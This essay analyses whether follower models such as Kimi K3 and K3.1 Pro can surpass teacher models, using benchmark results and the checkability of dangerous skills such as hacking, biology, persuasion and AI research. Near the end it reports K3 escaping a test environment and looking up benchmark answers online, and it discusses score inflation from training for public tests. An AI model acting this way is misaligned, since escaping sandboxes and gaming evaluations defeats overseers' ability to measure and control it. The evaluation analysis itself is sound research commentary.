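Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. According to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the newer model has the same architecture and 2.8 trillion parameters, but Moonshot used far more computing power on its post-training. The differences between the two models are therefore mostly due to post-training.

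The table gives results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, as reported by Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Scores are percentages except in the last row, which gives Elo ratings.

| Benchmark | How answers are marked | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a command line) | Program runs tests | 13 | 67 | below 67 |
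| AutomationBench-AA (office software) | Program checks the result | 58 | 73 | 70 |
| CritPt (research physics) | Program checks the answer | 23 | 25 | 32 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Stored answers | 47 | 52 | 61 |
| GDP.pdf (long professional documents) | Model judge with a rubric | – | 31 | 26 |
| GDPval-AA (office work) | Model judges choose between two | 1,534 | 1,846 | 1,866 |

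Kimi's score rose by 54 points on Terminal-Bench, 5 on Humanity's Last Exam and 2 on CritPt. All three benchmarks have right answers, so checkability doesn't explain the difference. Post-training seems to have made Kimi much better at carrying out long sequences of actions but added little expert knowledge. This fits the earlier finding that a checker can reward a model for recalling a fact but can't teach it a new one. In July, thezvi had already judged in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training.

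K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. The test has 66 tasks, so Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 64%, was only two tasks behind. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, slightly behind Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

K3 scored 13% on the new version of Terminal-Bench. Moonshot's launch figures had placed it second on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world’s largest open-weight AI model*. The new version may have lowered every model's score, so this doesn't prove that Moonshot had trained for the old test. But a follower's rank on an established test can be a poor guide to its score on the next one.

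AutomationBench-AA is evidence that followers can do well on private problems too. Artificial Analysis runs it on 657 such tasks, including updating records across several business applications. A program, rather than a judge, checks whether the model reached each objective, and the model scores zero on a task if it breaks a rule. K3.1 Pro beat Opus 5.5 by 3 points. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 had already led all models on this test when it came out.

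The security results suggest that scarce environments aren't the whole explanation. Moonshot credits K3.1 Pro's better hacking skills to security material in its training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It then removed the security data from both stages for the version it planned to release openly. On an internal test built from recently discovered vulnerabilities, the full model solved 90.5% of tasks, the version without security data 81.0%, and the old K3 33.3%, according to kv.by. If these company figures are right, most of the gain came from other training. K3 had scored 32.2% on an exploit-writing benchmark, against 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

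K3.1 Pro did worst on scientific work. On Terminal-Bench Science, which is also graded by automated tests, Moonshot reports 38.1% for K3.1 Pro, 63.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The format is the same as in Terminal-Bench 4.0, where K3.1 Pro did about as well as Opus and better than Astra. We can't tell from the scores whether Moonshot had too few scientific tasks to train on or the model lacks the scientific knowledge they require.

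A few days after K3.1 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis replaced much of its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into a single score. About 60% of the new version uses private problems or hidden answers. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. K3.1 Pro fell from 55 to 46, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58.

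IT之家, a Chinese technology site, takes this to mean that developers had inflated their scores by training for public tests, and that private problems removed the inflation. That is probably part of the explanation, but for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the subject of a test predicts the gap better than whether its problems are private. Its two most glaring gaps were on parts of the index that aren't private. It scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a harder selection of expert questions, against 68% for Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench Science, against 63% for Astra. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, it scored 25.5%, almost the same as Google's Gemini 4 Argon (25.7%), though Opus 5.5 led. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28% on the same test.

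### Office work and writing

GDPval-AA is the clearest test of the fourth premise among these benchmarks, because no program can mark its answers. Models complete 220 professional tasks, and judges choose the better of two submissions. K3.1 Pro came third, 20 points behind Opus 5.5, so on the usual Elo scale judges would prefer Opus's work in about 53% of comparisons. They would prefer K3.1 Pro's work to K3's about 86% of the time. A follower therefore went from well behind to almost level in three months.

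The judges, however, are all language models. Artificial Analysis's November description lists GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. One of them judges each comparison and sees the task, the reference files and both submissions, but not the names of the models that produced them. The October scores may have come from a slightly different set of judges, because Artificial Analysis changes them from time to time. The first version of the test had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns From Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*.

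A follower that has copied Claude's style may score higher with a Claude judge for that reason. When Artificial Analysis checked a similar panel of AI judges on legal tasks, it found minimal bias toward models from the judges' own companies. That is somewhat reassuring, since a judge that doesn't favour models from its own company is probably less likely to favour models that imitate them.

The second problem is harder to rule out. Opus 5 and the other judges are older or smaller than the best models they compare. If they can't recognise what makes Opus 5.5's analysis better than Kimi's, they will choose more or less at random, and the ratings will be close. A 20-point gap could therefore mean that the two models are nearly equal, or that both are good enough to satisfy the judges. Expert readers could settle this, but they would have to read hundreds of long submissions.

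Code Arena's front-end ranking is based on which of two generated web pages users prefer. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first with 1,679 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 1,631 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 1,618. K3 was the first Chinese model to lead the ranking. Users' preferences can depend on how a page looks, which is a matter of taste, as well as on whether it works, which a program can test.

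According to the same report, K3 scored only about 39% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90%. K3 therefore led in human voting but trailed badly on problems with checkable answers, the reverse of what the simple claim predicts. However, FrontierMath isn't much like the contests that DeepSeek V4 won. A student model learns from a checker only if it sometimes succeeds, and a weaker model may never solve a research-level problem.

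There is less evidence about writing. K3 rose from 38th to 9th on a general text ranking and reached the top ten in creative writing, but not first place, according to The Indian Express. It came first in three professional categories (science, law and government, and medicine). It also topped an internal ranking for editorial writing, ahead of Fable 5, but this result deserves little weight because outsiders can't check it.

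If the text ranking rests on users' votes, as the front-end one does, K3's first places in law and medicine don't show that its advice was correct, because users often can't tell, as with the early imitations of ChatGPT. Still, the results count against a strict version of the fourth premise. Earlier in 2026, Moonshot's K2.6 trailed the leading closed models on tests of human preference, according to *Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*. A few months later, K3 beat some of them on such tests.

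### What comparisons of released models cannot show

None of these results shows that a student beat its teacher, because nobody outside the companies knows which models the teachers were. Claude Opus 4.6 was only about two months old when CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, so any data copied from Claude probably came mostly from earlier versions. If those versions were weaker, DeepSeek's win over Opus 4.6 in mathematics probably means that it beat its teachers there too. Its loss on PortBench doesn't show that it lost to them, since its teachers may have done worse than Opus 4.6.

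thezvi thinks Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 partly from Claude, and largely from Fable, but Lambert doubts that Fable 5 was a teacher. If it was, the front-end ranking shows K3 overtaking a teacher on a task without a checker; otherwise, K3 only beat a competitor.

Moonshot allegedly trained on GPT-6 Astra's outputs. By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro beat Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (65.7% to 58.2%) and on SWE-Marathon, a test of extended coding (51.7 to 42.5), but lost by 30 points on Terminal-Bench Science. If K3.1 Pro was trained on Astra's outputs, it overtook its source on some checkable tasks and stayed far behind on others.

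We also can't tell from the scores how much of a follower's ability came from copying. thezvi calls distillation from Claude "nothing close to the whole story" for K3 and attributes many of its gains to size. He estimates that K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is at least as large as Claude Opus. He also notes that K3's preliminary rating on Epoch AI's index of capabilities fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. A model trained mostly on its own attempts could get the same scores as one trained mostly on a rival's answers, but only the second model's scores would be evidence about the teacher ceiling.

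Test conditions can also favour one model. thezvi points out that Moonshot ran K3 at maximum effort on all its benchmarks, usually with many more tokens than Fable or GPT-5.6 Sol used in similar tests. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, K3 took about 2.5 times as long per task as Claude Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A fixed token limit, such as CAISI's, puts a model that works this way at a disadvantage, and having no limit favours it. Scores from different editions of a benchmark aren't comparable either. K3's rating on GDPval-AA was 1,668 in one report and 1,534 in Franzen's table, although the model hadn't changed.

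When scores are near 100%, a small gap can reflect a large difference in ability. On the SMT contest, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek V4 96%, so DeepSeek failed four times as often. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a problem were higher by a factor of $(99/1)/(96/4)\approx4.1$. On PortBench, where the scores were 78% and 44%, the factor was about 4.5. A 3-point gap on an easy test can therefore correspond to about the same difference in ability as a 34-point gap on a harder one. The comparison is rough, since PortBench gives partial credit, and a 3-point gap on a short contest may come down to one or two problems. By the same measure, DeepSeek led Opus 4.6 on OTIS-AIME (97% to 92%) by a factor of about 2.8, more than any lead Opus had over it elsewhere in the table.

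The best evidence of followers overtaking their sources comes from contest mathematics, where the tests also have the least room left to show a difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that tests meant to challenge models for years now saturate within months. Artificial Analysis dropped the AIME 2025 contest from its index in an earlier revision. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) also dropped GPQA-Diamond as saturated and gave more weight to held-out tests "to prevent gaming". On FrontierMath, which still had room at the top when K3 came out, the follower was about 50 points behind.

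Comparisons with the newest model also go out of date quickly. On 28 October, less than a week after Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place on its new index.

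## How checkable dangerous capabilities are

A follower can improve without a stronger model to copy if it has plenty of problems and a program to check the answers. Some dangerous skills meet these conditions much better than others. Safety tests often cover four dangerous skills: breaking into computer systems, helping to make biological or chemical weapons, persuading people, and automating AI research.

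The table rates dangerous capabilities on Wei's five properties, resettability and supply. AI research has two columns because writing fast, correct code is much easier to check than choosing a good research question. The ratings are rough judgments that assume simulated targets for cyberattacks, physical experiments for biology and chemistry, and real people for persuasion.

| | Cyberattacks | Biology and chemistry | Persuasion | AI research: engineering | AI research: ideas |
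|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Fast | Partly | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Scalable | Mostly | No | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Low noise | Mostly | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Continuous reward | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Resettable | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Large supply with checks | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |

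### Cyberattacks

A machine can usually tell whether an attack has worked, because the attacker either gains control of a system or doesn't, however a teacher model would rate the method. In this respect, hacking is more like the remainder problem than the essay. A developer can also restore a simulated target after every attempt.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how far two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, trail the best closed models. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. On 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

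Both models were further behind on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading models for hacking. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

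AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. When a model stalls partway through one, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't tune its set-up to maximize their performance.

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in the length of tasks that models can handle. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimates the length of tasks, measured in human experts' time, that the leading models complete with an 80% success rate. From late 2024 to February 2026, that length doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lead of 4 to 7 months lets the leading models handle tasks about $2^{4/4.7}\approx1.8$ to $2^{7/4.7}\approx2.8$ times as long. The difference may now be larger,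 because two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend. AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open models will make the same jump.

These results don't show whether any student overtook its teacher. Lebovic found that GLM-5.1 beat its alleged teacher, Opus 4.6, at exploiting vulnerabilities that were not public. In AISI's tests, the newer GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and did worse on the simulated network. The evidence that a student has passed its teacher at hacking is therefore mixed, and the two sets of tests are not directly comparable.

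In July 2026, CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with AISI of Moonshot's Kimi K3. One of the tests, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark that measures how far a model gets toward turning each of 41 known flaws in a browser component into a working attack. K3 scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026) notes in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the American models are not named. The most severe outcome is running any code the attacker likes on the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

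On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

These gaps don't require K3 to be much worse at each step. Suppose a model completes every step with the same probability $q$ and stops at its first failure. The average number of steps it completes is then

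$$q+q^2+\dots+q^{32}=\frac{q\,(1-q^{32})}{1-q}.$$

An average of 17 steps corresponds to a $q$ of about 96%, and an average of 28.5 to about 99%. This is a crude simplification because some steps are harder than others and models tend to stall at particular ones. It also predicts that K3 would finish about a quarter of its attempts, but K3 finished only one in ten. Still, it shows how a small difference in reliability at each step can lead to a large difference in how far a model gets in a long attack.

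The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so these models' scores are higher than an ordinary customer could get. The public versions refuse some requests for help with hacking, and a follower that trains on their answers can't learn much from those requests. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why K3 trailed, and this is one way it could.

Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro, is the best evidence that a follower can improve at hacking mostly through its own training. The model's extra post-training included reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot found that hacking material had got into both its training text and its practice environments, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed this material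 before the release because it did not want an open model to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company.

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on Moonshot's own test to 19%, but more than four fifths of the improvement over K3 remained. Much of what remained probably comes from general practice at programming and long tasks, since finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as fixing one. So a follower could produce a capable hacking model without intending to.

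These are Moonshot's own figures, and nobody outside the company has verified them. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) adds that DeepSeek's rival V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, by Moonshot's count. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, so some of K3.1 Pro's general skill may have come from Claude.

### Biology and chemistry

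The result of a laboratory experiment doesn't depend on the teacher model, just as the answer to a math problem doesn't. But an experiment can take days or weeks, uses up materials, requires skill, and can fail because of a small mistake unrelated to the model's advice. Experiments are therefore too slow for training a student model that learns from thousands of attempts per problem.

Developers can instead train and test models on biology questions with stored answers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) cites evidence that leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. But it notes that these benchmarks don't show whether novices can get this knowledge out of a model or apply it over a long project.

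Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, the largest public trial of its kind. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were small pilots or brief. Both groups attempted a connected series of laboratory tasks, one with help from language models available in mid-2025 and the other with the internet alone. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew which results belonged to which group.

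Access to the models did not significantly increase the share of people who finished the series. About 5.2% of the group with models finished, compared with 6.6% of the group without. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

The trial was so small that it might easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. Telling a 5% rate from a 10% one with 80% reliability takes about 430 people per group, and this trial had about 77. It also tested models that are now more than a year old.

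The trial took a summer and 153 people to compare two conditions once. Reinforcement learning compares thousands of answers at every step, and each comparison made this way would be as noisy as the trial. No developer can train a follower or any other model directly on results like these, at least for tasks that people carry out by hand.

A model can be trained on stored questions, but this rewards a stand-in for laboratory success. A follower's model could overtake its teacher on such questions, as students do on contest mathematics, without giving more useful advice in the laboratory. Training against an incomplete rubric can have the same problem. Training with a checker also can't supply facts the model has never encountered, so its training text, or a better-informed teacher, still limits what it knows.

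### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to check than the quality of an essay. Readers may disagree about which essay on the Treaty of Versailles is best, but a developer can test whether an essay convinces people that the treaty made a second war likely by asking them what they believe before and after they read it. Although the crowd workers who preferred confident but false answers from early imitations of ChatGPT were poor judges of accuracy, their preferences were quite a good measure of what convinces people.

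*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than champion debaters and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A donation is a good measure because it is an action rather than a stated opinion, and a teacher model's judgment doesn't affect whether it happened.

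The study shows that AI systems can be more persuasive than human experts, even though no program can check whether an argument is convincing. It doesn't show a student overtaking a teacher, because the debaters and canvassers weren't the systems' teachers.

Training on people's responses is difficult because the responses are noisy. Suppose people give their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 30 points between people, and one version of a model is truly one point more persuasive than another. For that difference to be twice its standard error, a developer would need about 7,200 people to talk to each version. At ten minutes each, the 14,400 conversations would take 2,400 hours. A program can compare two models on the remainder problem in seconds.

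A company with millions of users gets responses much more cheaply than a laboratory that has to recruit people, so the advantage Kevin Xu sees in a parent company's products would apply here too. But users' behavior in a chat is a weaker measure than a controlled experiment, because a developer can't easily tell whether the model changed somebody's mind or merely agreed with them. It is even harder to measure whether a change of opinion lasts, since the developer has to ask the same people again weeks later.

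Using another model as the audience would remove most of the cost, but the student would learn what convinces that model. If the teacher were the audience, the student would again be learning from the teacher's judgments. Persuasion therefore falls between hacking and laboratory biology in how easily it can be checked. A student could overtake its teacher by learning from real people, but progress would be slow and expensive unless it already had a large audience.

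### AI research

Much of AI research is engineering, such as making a training program run faster without changing its results. Developers can time the new version and catch most mistakes by comparing its output with the original's. They can also repeat the work as often as they like, and they have large amounts of their own code to practise on.

Companies report rapid progress on this part. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had produced more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and measures the amount of code, not its value. But companies generally merge code only after it passes tests or review, so the figure suggests that the models are reliable at engineering.

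Research ideas are different. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference. The agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

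The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both papers. Two papers are a small sample, and authors might undervalue an approach that differs from their own. Even so, the agents succeeded only at the part of the job that a program can check, as verifier's law predicts.

Kirgis and colleagues' grading method also shows why a follower can't easily train on research ideas. They graded the work by hand because they considered the alternatives inadequate. Narrow tasks with automatic checks leave out open-ended research, and peer review of AI-written papers is overloaded and inconsistent. To reward good ideas in training, a developer would need thousands of these expert judgments, each from someone who had thought about the question for months.

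Automating only the engineering can still speed up research, but by a limited amount. Suppose engineering takes 60% of a project's time, and choosing questions and interpreting results takes the rest. If models make the engineering ten times faster, the project goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if engineering were instant, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. The limit would be higher if researchers used the saved time to test more ideas, since running an experiment is often the only way to tell whether an idea is good. Each experiment would still need computing power, which followers often lack.

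### Where a follower needs a teacher least

Of the four capabilities, hacking seems to be the one a follower can learn with the least help from a stronger teacher. Simulated attacks have nearly every property that made contest mathematics trainable, and K3.1 Pro's scores suggest that ordinary programming practice carries over to hacking. The engineering in AI research is at least as checkable as hacking, but it is only part of what makes AI research powerful. Checking persuasion requires many people, and checking biology and chemistry requires laboratories.

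But followers are far behind the leaders at hacking, where they should be closest if this is right. K3 scored less than half as high as the leading models on ExploitBench, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 32% of CAISI's security challenges against GPT-5.5's 71%. A checker lets a model improve without a teacher, but the improvement can still be slow and expensive.

If K3 never fully exploits any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, rewarding only full success teaches it nothing. A stronger model's successful attempts would be most useful on such tasks, so a follower may need a teacher for the hardest attacks even though it can practise easier ones alone. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 strong on self-contained tasks and particularly good at adapting publicly known techniques. One would expect a follower's model to know these techniques without help from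 a rival.

Realistic places to practise are also scarce. Human experts build AISI's simulated networks, and in May 2026 AISI had only two. Its collection of narrow tasks included just six that would take an expert eight hours or more. A developer training a model would need far more variety, or the model would learn the particular network instead of the skill. A follower can build its own networks, but that takes experts and time, judging by the prices that Barber and Denain collected.

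Running the attempts is the cheaper part. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, so a thousand attempts would cost about $46,000 and $1,200 respectively. A developer pays less than the advertised price to run its own model.

Practice environments must also be hard to cheat. According to Constantin, K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 for escaping a test environment and looking up a benchmark's answers online. A checker that tests only the answer would count this as success. During training, it would reward the behaviour, and the model would get better at finding answers instead of working them out.

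Success in a simulation may not carry over to real targets either. AISI's networks have no defenders responding to an attack, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and their builders deliberately included a route through them. CAISI concludes from K3's one complete attack that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems when directed to and already given access. That is worrying, but it doesn't show that the model can break into a well-defended organisation. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how these skills will carry over to defended systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests.

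A follower can't fill this gap by practising on real systems. That would be a crime, and a real target also doesn't reset after a failed attempt. Its owner may notice and repair the flaw. The part of hacking that matters most for harm is therefore less checkable than the part that models practise.

The ranking could also change if biology became easier to check. With a program that accurately predicted the results of biological experiments, a developer could check a model's work quickly and repeatedly without waiting for the laboratory, more like the way hacking is checked now. A follower with such a program could improve its model without a stronger teacher.

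Accuracy would be the hard part. In an ordinary use such as screening possible medicines, if 1% of the candidates work and the program passes all of these plus 5% of the rest, only about 17% of the candidates it passes will work. A student trained against the program would also learn to propose candidates that exploit its mistakes, as students do with an imperfect judge. Developers would need laboratory results to find and correct those mistakes, so better simulation would reduce the need for physical experiments but not remove it.
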